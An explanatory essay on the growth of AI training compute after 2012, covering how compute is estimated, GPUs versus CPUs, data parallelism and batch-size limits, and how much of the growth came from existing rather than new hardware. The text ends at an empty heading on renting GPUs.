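# Why AI training compute grew so fast after 2012, and how much came from existing hardware

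## What training compute is and what "repurposing" could mean

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations computers perform in the final training run of one AI model. Nearly all the models discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Inference is running the finished model to serve users. Developers pay for the final training run once, and for inference as long as anyone uses the model.

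Training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, according to an addendum to OpenAI's blog analysis *AI and compute* (2018). This roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After 2012, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of four to ten a year, depending on the source and the years measured. Chips improved much more slowly than that, so developers must have used many more of them to train each model. One suggestion is that many of these chips already existed and were being used for something else.

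### Units and the formula

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. OpenAI measured training compute in petaflop/s-days because totals in single operations are unwieldy. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip common in recent AI data centres, at close to 10^15 FLOP/s. At that speed, one H100 would deliver a petaflop/s-day in about a day, but in practice it would need two or three days because no training run keeps its chips at full speed.

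The H100 is a GPU, or graphics processing unit. GPUs do many simple calculations in parallel, and manufacturers first sold them for video games, which require computing the colour of many pixels at once. Training a neural network also consists largely of simple calculations that can be done in parallel. Google also designs its own chip for neural networks, the TPU (tensor processing unit), which did not originate in gaming.

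To estimate training compute from hardware, one multiplies four quantities:

C = N × P × T × U

Here N is the number of chips, P the peak speed of each chip, T the duration of the run and U the utilization, meaning the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. Utilization is below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips.

OpenAI worked the formula for AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012 that beat the older, hand-built systems by a wide margin and turned the field towards neural networks. AlexNet's developers reported that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, a model that Nvidia sold to gamers. With a peak of 0.00158 petaflop/s per card, and a utilization of 0.33 that OpenAI assumed from its own experience, the sum is:

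2 × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

That is about 5 × 10^17 operations. A machine that really sustained one petaflop/s would get through it in a little over eight minutes.

Another way to estimate the same number is to count the operations the network requires, without using hardware figures. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, and the forward pass for each image took 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs, or 1.5 billion operations. The backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so including it roughly triples the total. OpenAI gets 0.0054 petaflop/s-days this way, within 10% of the hardware estimate.

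Both methods are still in use. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware formula to regulators, partly because companies then have to reveal less about their models. They give 20% to 60% as the usual range of utilization for language models. *Estimation* is the rulebook of Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. It gives a range of 30% to 50% for large runs and recommends counting operations instead where the details are public. OpenAI's 33% falls within both ranges.

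### What OpenAI measured in 2018

OpenAI applied the two methods to well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to allow an estimate. It counted operations for most of them and used GPU time for the sizeable minority where it couldn't. Where it could do both, it used one to check the other. Among its published examples, the two estimates differ most for Neural Architecture Search, a project that trained 12,800 small networks on 800 GPUs. Counting operations gave 22 petaflop/s-days, and GPU time gave 31. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two to three.

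The headline finding was that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and had grown more than 300,000-fold, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the program from Google's DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. At the pace of Moore's law the same years would have brought a sevenfold increase. (A figure of 3.5 months also circulates. It comes from the original wording of the post, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes.)

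Errors in single estimates matter little because the rise is so large. If OpenAI was wrong by a factor of three at both ends, in opposite directions, the true increase would be between about 33,000-fold and 2.7 million-fold, and the doubling time between roughly three months and a little over four. The choice of systems is a more serious worry, since OpenAI had only fifteen and picked them for being large. But its figure was a fair description of the period, because *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used a bigger dataset, assembled by different rules, and found a doubling every 3.7 months across 31 systems from the same years, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months.

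Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for leading language models since 2020.

The formula shows where a 300,000-fold rise could have come from. Utilization cannot exceed 1, so it could at most have tripled from AlexNet's assumed 0.33. Duration could have grown more, but even the leading runs of recent years last two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, or about ten to twenty-five times as long as AlexNet's. Even with both at their limits, the number of chips and the speed of each would together have to account for a factor of more than 4,000. OpenAI attributed the rise partly to better chips, but mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

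Training compute is measured per model. It excludes the trial runs that developers make before the final one, and it is not the total capacity that the world, or a company, devotes to AI. OpenAI chose it as the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Because the figure is per model, it can rise steeply without anyone buying new machines, if one run uses a larger share of the existing ones. Before 2012 that share was tiny because only a limited number of chips could usefully work on one network.

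### Hernandez's explanation

The idea that the chips already existed comes from Danny Hernandez, who produced the 2018 analysis at OpenAI with Dario Amodei. In the interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Arden Koehler asked him why people had begun to increase compute in particular around 2012, when better algorithms and more data also drive progress.

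His answer was that compute was faster to increase than the number of researchers, because "capital moves around maybe faster than people". New algorithms come from researchers, many of whom need a PhD, which takes years. He granted that more students were entering PhD programmes than before, but said the world held a huge amount of computation that was not being used for AI and could be moved over quickly. Asked by Koehler for specifics, he named Google's and Amazon's clouds (computers that those companies rent out) and the gaming machines on people's desks.

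This was a spoken answer in a podcast, given without figures, and it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out theory. It contains two claims. The first is that compute can grow faster than the research workforce, and the second is that the early growth drew on machines that already existed. The first could be true without the second, because buying new chips also takes less time than training researchers. So evidence that compute grew faster than the number of researchers does not show that existing machines supplied the compute.

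Hernandez also doesn't clearly distinguish existing machines from new ones. Right after the gaming PCs, he mentions "a lot of GPUs that you could buy to do AI research", which may well be newly made. Three years later, in another podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), he attributes about 40,000-fold of the growth between 2012 and 2018 to higher spending and about eightfold to Moore's law. This is ambiguous in the same way, because the spending could include both renting servers already in data centres and buying new ones.

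A supply of idle or movable chips also doesn't explain why anyone wanted them. Hernandez explained the demand in the 2020 interview as well, saying that after AlexNet, people saw they could improve their systems by scaling them up, and they kept paying as long as the returns exceeded the cost. If he is right, the existing stock of chips explains why supply did not hold them back.

OpenAI had made a related point about future growth in its 2018 post. Most neural-network compute at the time went to inference, so companies could "repurpose or afford to purchase" much larger fleets of chips for training. Hernandez recalled to Koehler that, perhaps in 2013 or 2014, Google calculated it would have to double its data centres just to run the model if something like a fifth of searches came in by voice. The training runs of 2018 were small by comparison. OpenAI believed that the largest used hardware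 costing single-digit millions of dollars. Its phrase covers two different ways to get more training compute, which are using inference chips a company already has and buying new chips with the revenue from inference.

### Four meanings of repurposing

People use the word, or the idea, for at least four things.

The simplest form of repurposing is moving an installed machine to a new job. A student trains a network overnight on a PC previously used for games. A cloud company moves servers from web traffic to a research team, or an AI company takes chips off inference for a few weeks to use them in a training run. The installed stock (all the computing hardware in place at a given date) stays the same size. The lead time, the delay between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it, can be very short because nobody has to wait for a delivery. But a training run can never use more than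 the whole stock, and much of that stock is the wrong kind of hardware.

Buying new chips designed for another market differs from putting existing chips to a new use, though gaming cards make the two easy to confuse. When researchers buy new cards, they reuse only the design. Hernandez explained to Koehler why this was so valuable. For decades, a specialized chip might be two to four times better than a general-purpose processor, but it cost a lot to develop, and ordinary processors overtook it within two to four years. GPUs avoided this problem because video games gave them a mass market, so AI researchers got a fast parallel chip whose development gamers had largely paid for. But a newly bought card still adds to the installed stock. AlexNet is hard to classify. Hernandez described it as roughly "somebody's souped-up gaming rig", but the formula can't show whether its cards were already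 in use for games or bought new, because N is 2 either way.

A chipmaker can also make fewer gaming cards and more chips for AI data centres on the same production lines. This saves the time and money needed to build a new factory. The chips are new, and their number depends on the factory's capacity and how much of it other customers give up.

The last meaning is reusing buildings and power connections, though again with new computing hardware. A company clears the old servers out of a data centre, or takes over an industrial site that already has a large electricity supply, and fills it with new AI chips. This can save considerable time compared with building a data centre, which Epoch AI says takes about two years at gigawatt scale.

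Repurposed hardware, in the strict sense, means machines bought for another job and later moved to AI training. Only these machines count toward how much of the growth came from existing hardware. Borrowed designs, switched production lines and reused sites help explain why the growth was so fast, because each cut a cost or a delay, but counting the chips involved as existing hardware would inflate the estimate.

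Even the strict sense is hard to apply in some cases. A cloud company may buy GPUs to rent to any customer, and if the first customer is an AI laboratory, the GPUs had no earlier use. If the company bought them because it expected such customers, they are new AI hardware, even though they were already installed when the laboratory rented them. Repurposed hardware is also hard to count when the company replaces it. Suppose a company moves 1,000 servers from web search to training, then orders 1,000 more to maintain its search capacity. The training run used repurposed hardware and started months earlier than it otherwise could have. But by the end of the year the company owns 1,000 more servers, and a count of purchases would attribute the whole expansion to new hardware.

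## Before 2013: graphics cards made for games and spare capacity in data centres

From 1959 to 2012, training compute doubled roughly every two years, which is the pattern that steady spending per experiment would produce if chips delivered twice as much computing per dollar every two years. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, argue that neural networks grew in proportion to the hardware, so the cost of running them stayed largely stable. They put the improvement in hardware at about 50,000-fold by one measure, or nearly sixteen doublings. Fifty-three years at the pace of Moore's law would give about 26, so either that measure covers fewer years or the fit is loose. OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude when it estimated the compute of these older systems. Flat spending is therefore an inference from two rough trends, and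 laboratory budget records could still contradict it.

OpenAI suggested that the pace was slow because researchers could use only so much compute and were willing to spend only so much on bigger experiments. The booms and busts in AI investment barely show in its data. This may be partly because a lot of the boom money went into expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules. OpenAI left these out because it counted only systems that learn.

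Spending more would also have achieved little. In *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture and Chip Design* (2019), Jeffrey Dean of Google recalls a surge of excitement about neural networks in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Computers could then handle only very small problems, and most researchers moved on to other methods. By his account, computers became powerful enough for realistic problems only in the later 2000s. At the pace of Moore's law, a laboratory that multiplied its budget by ten in 1990 would have gained less than seven years. To match the computing power of 2009, it would have needed around 700 times its budget, for a method that no one had yet shown to work on large problems.

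Meanwhile, other people were buying a lot of computing power for other purposes. The servers in large data centres and the graphics cards in gaming PCs both turned out to suit neural networks.

### Google's spare servers

A company that serves web users needs enough machines for its busiest hours, so some are idle the rest of the time. From 2006, Google's engineers discussed adding GPUs or custom chips to the company's data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that they decided against it because the few applications that could use such hardware could run "virtually for free" on excess capacity. In 2013 they changed their minds because of a forecast of demand for speech recognition, and decided to design the TPU.

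Jouppi and colleagues don't say how large the excess was, and they were explaining a decision about special hardware in general, not necessarily hardware for training neural networks. But Google did train very large networks on ordinary servers in these years. In 2011 and 2012, a small team there wrote DistBelief, a program that spread the training of one network over many machines. These machines had only CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any computer.

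*Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, by Dean, Corrado and colleagues, describes the two ways DistBelief divides the work. The system splits the network across several machines, so that the network can be larger than any one machine could hold. It also runs several copies of the whole network, each on its own portion of the data. The copies send their proposed changes to a group of servers that store the parameters, and fetch updated parameters from them. The copies don't wait for one another, so many of them work with slightly outdated parameters. The team had little theory to show that this was safe, but it worked remarkably well in practice.

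*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known result. The team trained a network with 1 billion parameters to find patterns in 10 million unlabelled still images from YouTube videos. One copy of the network occupied 169 machines, each with 16 processor cores, and five copies trained at once. The run used 1,000 machines for three days. Afterwards, one artificial neuron responded strongly to human faces. Used as a face detector, it was right 81.7% of the time, against 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other neurons responded to cats and human bodies.

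The evidence that these machines normally had other work is indirect. Dean and colleagues designed the software to keep running when copies of the network are taken offline or restarted at random, and they mention large shared clusters as a setting where simpler methods scale badly. Their largest network, with 1.7 billion parameters, trained only about 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one, so they were willing to waste most of the added capacity. When they compared training methods, their stated aim was the best accuracy in the least time, "regardless of resource requirements". That aim makes more sense if extra machines cost them almost nothing than if they had to buy each one. So this is probably a case of repurposed hardware in the strict sense, although Google might have set some of the servers aside for research from the start.

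### Why gaming cards suited neural networks

To draw a three-dimensional scene, a game multiplies the coordinates of each object's corners by a small table of numbers to find their positions on the screen. It then works out a colour for each pixel, largely by multiplying and adding. Few of these calculations depend on one another, so a GPU can spread them over hundreds of simple cores. A layer of a neural network involves similar calculations. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, which make up most of the network's parameters, and adds up the products. Neurons in the same layer don't depend on one another's results, so a GPU can compute them in parallel too.

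A CPU devotes much of its circuitry to work other than arithmetic. Some of it predicts which instruction will come next, for example, because ordinary programs branch unpredictably. Dean points out that neural networks don't need this circuitry, since they repeat a small number of operations, mainly matrix multiplications.

For years, programmers who wanted to use a graphics card (GPU) for other arithmetic had to express their calculations as graphics, storing numbers as images and writing formulas as instructions for shading pixels. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which lets programmers write general calculations for its GPUs in a variant of the common programming language C. CUDA also ran on Nvidia gaming cards that people already owned, so a researcher with a recent gaming PC could start experimenting after installing some software.

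In 2009, *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, by Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford, provided one of the first demonstrations of training large networks on GPUs. It adapted two learning methods to the hardware. For deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, the speed-up over a dual-core CPU was up to 70 times in one version of the abstract and 55 times in another. According to the second version, the training time for a network with 100 million parameters fell from several weeks to about a day. For sparse coding, which represents each image as a combination of a few simple features, the speed-up was 5 to 16 times over previous methods.

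Thompson and colleagues put the early speed-up from graphics cards at 5 to 15 times, growing to more than 35 times by 2012. They cite the Stanford work for the lower figure, but it matches only the sparse-coding result, so it understates the gain for deep networks. For the higher figure they cite a performance guide that Nvidia, which sells the cards, published in 2017 for a much later chip, so it is weak evidence about 2012. The speed-up also looks larger when the comparison is with a dual-core CPU rather than a 16-core server. These sources probably can't support an estimate more precise than a gain of between ten and a hundred times for suitable networks.

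That is still a large jump for hardware that people could buy in a computer shop. At the pace of Moore's law, a 35-fold gain takes about ten years.

### Three systems compared

GPUs' limited memory helps explain why Google used CPUs. According to Dean and colleagues, a card typically had less than 6 gigabytes, and the speed-up was small if the network didn't fit. For a speech network that did fit on a GPU, their cluster reached the same accuracy in less than a tenth of the time one GPU needed. But the fastest method in their comparison ran 200 copies of the network, each spread over several machines, and few others had enough servers to do this.

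Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto split AlexNet between their two gaming cards because it was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one. The main limits on the network's size were the cards' memory and how long the three were willing to wait for it to train.

The following year a group at Stanford, with one co-author from Nvidia, combined the two approaches by linking many GPUs into a cluster. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) describes a system of 16 servers, each with four GTX 680 gaming cards. ("COTS HPC" stands for "commodity off-the-shelf high-performance computing".) Three of these servers could train a network the size of Google's in a couple of days, and all 16 could train one with 11.2 billion parameters in about three days.

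| System | Hardware | Training time | Parameters | Machine-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's image experiment | 1,000 servers, 16,000 CPU cores | 3 days | 1 billion | 3,000 |
| AlexNet | 1 PC, 2 GTX 580 cards | 5 to 6 days | about 60 million | about 5.5 |
| Stanford cluster, smaller run | 3 servers, 12 GTX 680 cards | about 2 days | 1 billion | about 6 |
| Stanford cluster, largest run | 16 servers, 64 GTX 680 cards | about 3 days | 11.2 billion | about 48 |

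Machine-days are a crude measure of cost, because a server with four GPUs costs more than one without, but that price difference could not offset a gap of 500 to 1. Coates and colleagues give no prices, but they call the expense of training at Google's scale "overwhelming" and say it was probably beyond most researchers in the field. When their paper came out, The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) presented the system as a way for companies and institutions short of money to do this research.

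The number of machines is a poor measure of training compute, however. Coates and colleagues estimated that a GTX 680 could run at about 1 teraflop/s (10^12 operations per second) with well-written code. Twelve cards running for two days could therefore perform at most about 0.024 petaflop/s-days, roughly four times AlexNet's total. If Google's run needed a similar number of operations, its thousand servers did only a few times as much work as the two gaming cards that trained AlexNet.

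The Stanford cluster counts as new AI hardware because university staff built it from gaming cards for this research. Of the three systems, Google's is therefore the most likely to have run on repurposed machines. It used CPUs, which the field was about to abandon for training. OpenAI's list of fifteen systems omits Google's and begins with AlexNet, so the growth OpenAI measured starts after the move from CPUs to GPUs. The large one-time gain from that move comes on top of the 300,000-fold rise.

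### How little had to be built

None of these groups had to design a chip. Google's researchers used ordinary servers, and the other two groups used graphics cards that Nvidia had already developed for gamers. Dean estimates that a new chip often takes 18 to 24 months from the start of the project to installation in a data centre.

The researchers did have to write software, and small groups managed it. AlexNet had three authors, the Stanford cluster paper six and the DistBelief paper twelve. Some people worked on more than one paper. Andrew Ng of Stanford co-wrote the 2009 GPU paper, both Google papers and the 2013 cluster paper.

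Using the cards efficiently was still hard. Coates and colleagues' first code for a central step in training ran at 300 gigaflop/s (a gigaflop/s is 10^9 operations per second) on cards capable of more than 1,000. To speed it up, they changed the network slightly so that groups of neurons took input from the same patch of the image. This split the calculation into ordinary matrix multiplications, for which fast code existed, and the main steps ran at 700 to 900 gigaflop/s.

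Slow connections between servers were another obstacle. If every GPU holds its own copy of a network with 250 million parameters, it can work out the parameter changes for one image in milliseconds, but sending them to another server over ordinary Ethernet takes at least eight seconds. Coates and colleagues instead gave each GPU one part of the network and connected the servers with InfiniBand, a much faster link used in supercomputers and also a standard product. Once someone has solved problems like these, others can copy the solution with almost no effort. Coates and colleagues expected that others could eventually package their methods into software libraries.

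Even so, the hardware had been on sale for years before most researchers used it. CUDA came out in 2007 and Raina and colleagues published in 2009, yet OpenAI describes the use of GPUs in machine learning as uncommon before 2012. Anyone could buy the cards, but most researchers had not yet seen a result that made learning to program them worth the trouble.

### What AlexNet's victory changed

In 2012 AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph and made an error if none was right. AlexNet had an error rate of 16%, compared with 26% for the 2011 winner, which used image features designed by hand. According to Dean, AlexNet's team was the only one that year to use a neural network. A year later the vast majority of entries used them, and the winning error rate fell to 11.7%.

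This changed how everyone else in the field thought about spending. Before 2012, a laboratory had little reason to expect much from spending more on a neural network. Afterwards, a team that kept to the older methods was about ten percentage points behind. Two consumer graphics cards and a few weeks of programming were enough to start catching up, and hardly anyone needed a new budget for that. The AlexNet team had also found that larger networks and longer training gave better results, and expected further gains simply from faster GPUs and bigger datasets. This fits Hernandez's account of why people kept paying.

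More compute didn't help every kind of network. Coates and colleagues trained a network with 11.2 billion parameters on the same sort of unlabelled images as Google had used. Its best face-detecting neuron was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the best one in their network of 1.8 billion parameters. For cats, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 69.4% in the larger network. They concluded that networks of this size might need new algorithms. On its own, this result would have been a poor argument for buying more GPUs. But extra compute visibly improved results for AlexNet, which learned from labelled photographs.

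At first the money went into more projects rather than bigger ones. Two of the next systems on OpenAI's list each trained on a single card of the same generation as AlexNet's. One trained for four days and the other for twelve, using about 0.002 and 0.006 petaflop/s-days respectively, so neither used much more compute than AlexNet. Most large training runs up to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs, because few laboratories had the software and the connections between GPUs to train one network on more.

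## 2013 to 2018: training one model on hundreds and then thousands of chips

Training one network on a thousand GPUs is much harder than using them to train a thousand small networks separately, because each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) describes parallelism, the extent to which a training run can usefully spread over many devices, as both a major enabler of the growth in compute and a limit on it. If researchers can't spread the work, a run may take too long to be practical, however many chips they have. A large stock of chips therefore did little for the biggest models until researchers found ways to train one model on many chips.

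### How data parallelism works

The usual method is data parallelism. In each step of training, the computer uses a batch of examples to calculate the gradient, which gives for each parameter how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. The learning rate sets how far each parameter then moves to reduce the error. With many GPUs, a step goes like this:

1. Every GPU starts with an identical copy of the network and receives its own share of the batch, for example 32 images.
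2. Each GPU runs its images through the network and calculates a gradient from them.
3. The GPUs exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Each GPU updates its copy with the average, so the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

These copies wait for one another, unlike those in Google's DistBelief, so training behaves as it would on one very large GPU, but every step includes an exchange of gradients. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) calculated the connection speed this required for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on GPU servers at Facebook. The network has about 25 million parameters, so each GPU produces 100 megabytes of gradients. An exchange moves about twice that amount and has to happen during the backward pass, which takes about 120 milliseconds. The servers therefore needed a connection of about 15 gigabits per second,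 and they had Ethernet cards rated at 50. At 50 gigabits per second, sending the gradients of a network with 250 million parameters takes less than 0.2 seconds, compared with the eight seconds or more that had discouraged the Stanford group in 2013.

Software also reduced the time lost to communication. A GPU calculates gradients layer by layer, so it can send one layer's gradients while calculating the next layer's. Goyal and colleagues also had servers exchange gradients in pairs, which took 10 rounds of messages for 32 servers, compared with 62 for passing the data around a ring. The paired method was three times faster.

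### Why each added chip helps less

Each GPU needs enough work in each step, or it spends most of its time waiting for the others. Using more GPUs therefore usually means using a larger batch, which helps only up to a point.

The gradient from a few examples is a rough estimate of the gradient over all the data. Averaging over more examples makes it more accurate, so each step can be larger and achieve more. Once the estimate is nearly exact, further examples cost just as much to process and hardly improve it. McCandlish and colleagues derive a formula for the improvement from one step with a batch of size B:

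improvement = largest possible improvement / (1 + B_noise / B)

B_noise is the gradient noise scale. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all parameters and divided by the squared size of the true gradient. When the batch size B is much smaller than B_noise, doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per step. When B equals B_noise, each step makes half the maximum progress. With a batch 10 times as large, each step makes 91% of the maximum, and with one 100 times as large, 99%.

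Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between S, the number of steps, and E, the number of examples the network processes to reach a given level of performance:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the smallest possible number of training steps, which would require enormous batches, and E_min is the smallest possible number of training examples, which would require tiny ones. The number of steps largely determines how long a run takes, and the number of examples determines how much compute it uses. The ratio E_min/S_min is called the critical batch size. A run at that batch size needs twice as many steps as S_min and twice as many examples as E_min.

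Suppose that a task needs at least 1,000 steps and at least 1 million examples, so the critical batch size is 1,000, and that each chip handles 10 examples per step:

| Chips | Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,010 | 101 million |

If every step takes equally long, going from 10 chips to 100 makes the run 5.5 times faster and uses 1.8 times as much compute. Going from 100 to 1,000 makes it only 1.8 times faster and uses 5.5 times as much compute. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the time by 8% and uses nine times as much compute. All four runs produce an equally good model, so a rise in training compute can partly reflect extra compute used to finish sooner. At the critical batch size, a run uses only twice the minimum compute, which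 is a small factor next to a 300,000-fold rise.

To test the theory, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks on a range of tasks at many batch sizes, choosing the best learning rate for each size. The critical batch size was about 200 images for recognizing handwritten digits, about 15,000 images for ImageNet, and about 3 million frames for the video game Dota 2, played one-against-one. Images and frames aren't directly comparable, but harder tasks generally had larger critical batch sizes, probably because their examples differ more from one another and it takes more of them to get a reliable average. The critical size also grows during training, and for ImageNet it started at only about 1,000.

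"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" describes the assumptions behind its derivation as unfounded, and the noise scale predicts the critical batch size only to within a factor of about ten. For one-against-one Dota, the prediction was ten times too low. The trade-off curve is better supported, since it fitted most of the paper's measured runs well.

The noise scale for Dota was roughly a thousand times that for simple Atari games, yet training a Dota player didn't take many more steps. McCandlish and colleagues thought this might mean that much of the extra computation needed to train more powerful models could run in parallel. If so, researchers could use more chips at once as they took on harder problems.

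### From 8 GPUs to 1,024

McCandlish and colleagues note that for several years people trained ImageNet networks with batches well below the size that later proved possible. Large batches often work only after careful adjustment, so the number of chips was limited partly because researchers didn't yet know how to make them work.

In June 2017, Goyal and colleagues scaled up the training of ResNet-50, which took 29 hours on 8 GPUs with a batch of 256 images. They moved to 256 GPUs and a batch of 8,192, 32 times as many of each, and multiplied the learning rate by 32 as well. They reasoned that one step 32 times as long should take the network about as far as 32 small steps in roughly the same direction. This fails early in training, when the network changes too fast for the direction to stay the same, so they started with the old learning rate and raised it gradually over the first five passes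 through the data.

Training now took one hour. The network misclassified 23.74% of the test images, compared with 23.60% for the original setup, a difference about the size of the random variation between runs. The error was 24.84% without the gradual start and 41.67% with the learning rate left at its old value. Training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, at about 90% of the ideal.

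The recipe stopped working soon afterwards. At a batch of about 16,000 the error rose to 24.79%, and above about 64,000 training failed altogether. Five times as much training data barely moved the limit. (The group didn't have enough GPUs for the largest batches and imitated them on one server by adding up gradients over several rounds before each update.)

Five months later, Akiba and Suzuki (2017) reported in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* that they had trained the same network in 15 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, with a batch of about 32,000. They changed the update rule at the start of training and raised the learning rate slowly. Their accuracy was 74.9%, which they called comparable, though it was more than a percentage point below Facebook's.

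| Experiment | GPUs | Batch size | Time | GPU-hours | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, baseline | 8 | 256 | 29 hours | 232 | 23.6% |
| Goyal and colleagues, large batch | 256 | 8,192 | 1 hour | 256 | 23.7% |
| Akiba and Suzuki | 1,024 | about 32,000 | 15 minutes | 256 | 25.1% |

The total GPU time hardly changed, so none of this raised the compute used to train ResNet-50. But a laboratory willing to wait a week for a result could now do over a hundred times as much computation in that time, if it had enough GPUs and a task suited to large batches.

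### OpenAI's periods

The number of chips per run had been rising for some years by then. OpenAI's 2018 analysis divides the growth into periods. From 2012 to 2014, runs used 1 to 8 GPUs with peak speeds of 1 to 2 teraflop/s each, for a total of 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days per run. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs with peak speeds of 5 to 10 teraflop/s each, for a total of 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days per run. Larger runs had limited value then because data parallelism gave diminishing returns.

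Both ends of the compute range rose a hundredfold between these periods. The number of chips accounts for a factor of 10 to 12 and the speed of each chip for about 5, which leaves a factor of up to 2 for longer runs or better utilization. The faster chips did not exist in 2012, so they were not part of that year's stock. They could have been used for something else before training these models, but only for a year or two.

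OpenAI says that in 2016 and 2017 several methods, including very large batches and architecture search, greatly raised the number of chips that could be used productively, at least for some applications. In architecture search, a program proposes network designs, trains each one briefly, and uses the scores to propose better designs. The GPUs train separate small networks and need to send back little more than a score, so Neural Architecture Search could use 800 GPUs at once, when most large runs had recently used 100 or fewer.

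OpenAI also lists expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero. When AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, it searches ahead before each move to find a better one than its network would pick alone. The network then learns to imitate the result of the search. The games don't depend on one another, so many machines can play at once, and most of the compute can go into playing. OpenAI called AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero the most visible public examples of massive parallelism.

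Some of these methods can be combined, which multiplies the number of chips a project can use. If a search trains 100 candidate networks at a time and each can use 100 chips, the project can use 10,000. Architecture search and self-play also suit scattered spare machines better than data parallelism does, because most of the machines can work for a long time without a fast connection to the rest. But OpenAI also credits the rise partly to TPUs and faster connections, which were new equipment.

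### Google's demand outgrows its spare servers

Google's early experiments probably ran on spare servers, but spare capacity could not have met the demand its engineers later projected for a neural network offered to all users. According to Jouppi and colleagues, they projected in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to run the speech-recognition networks.

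Dean describes the estimate as a back-of-the-envelope calculation with "bold-but-still-plausible" assumptions about how much more people would use a better speech system. In the interview with Koehler and colleagues, Hernandez gives a version in which a fifth of searches come in by voice, and he connects the estimate to WaveNet, which Google's DeepMind published only in 2016. The accounts from Google's engineers are more reliable here. The engineers say only that Google acted on the forecast and don't claim that the demand arrived.

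Dean points out that even if doubling the data centres had made economic sense, Google would still have had to pour concrete, arrange contracts with wind farms, and order and install the computers. Google also expected speech to be only the first of many products to use neural networks.

Google therefore designed the TPU for inference, aiming for ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU, and bought ordinary GPUs for training. Jouppi and colleagues report that the team designed, tested, built and installed the chip in 15 months, with the first ones in data centres in 2015. To avoid delays, the team made it a card that plugs into an existing server, as a GPU does, so Google could keep its buildings and many of its servers. On Google's own neural networks, the TPU ran on average 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs of the time.

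Part of that speed came from arithmetic with 8-bit whole numbers, which is usually precise enough for inference. Virtually all training used floating-point numbers, so the first TPUs were of little use for it. OpenAI's suggestion that companies could repurpose their inference chips for training was reasonable for GPUs, but chips are less useful for training the more closely they are designed for inference.

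The second generation of TPUs could both train models and run them. Dean explains that a training chip is harder to plan because no single chip can finish a large run in a reasonable time, so designers have to plan a whole computer, including the connections between its chips. Google linked 64 of the new devices, each with four chips, into a "pod" with a peak speed of 11.5 petaflop/s. At that speed, AlexNet's entire training run would take less than a minute. Google reports that one of its large translation models, which had taken a full day to train on 32 of the best GPUs on the market, took an afternoon on an eighth of a pod. A third-generation pod had 1,024 chips and a peak speed of more than 100 petaflop/s.

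From 2013, Google's plans for both inference and training relied on new chips. Google may well have kept using idle servers for smaller experiments, but by then CPUs were a poor choice for a large training run.

### GPUs for rent

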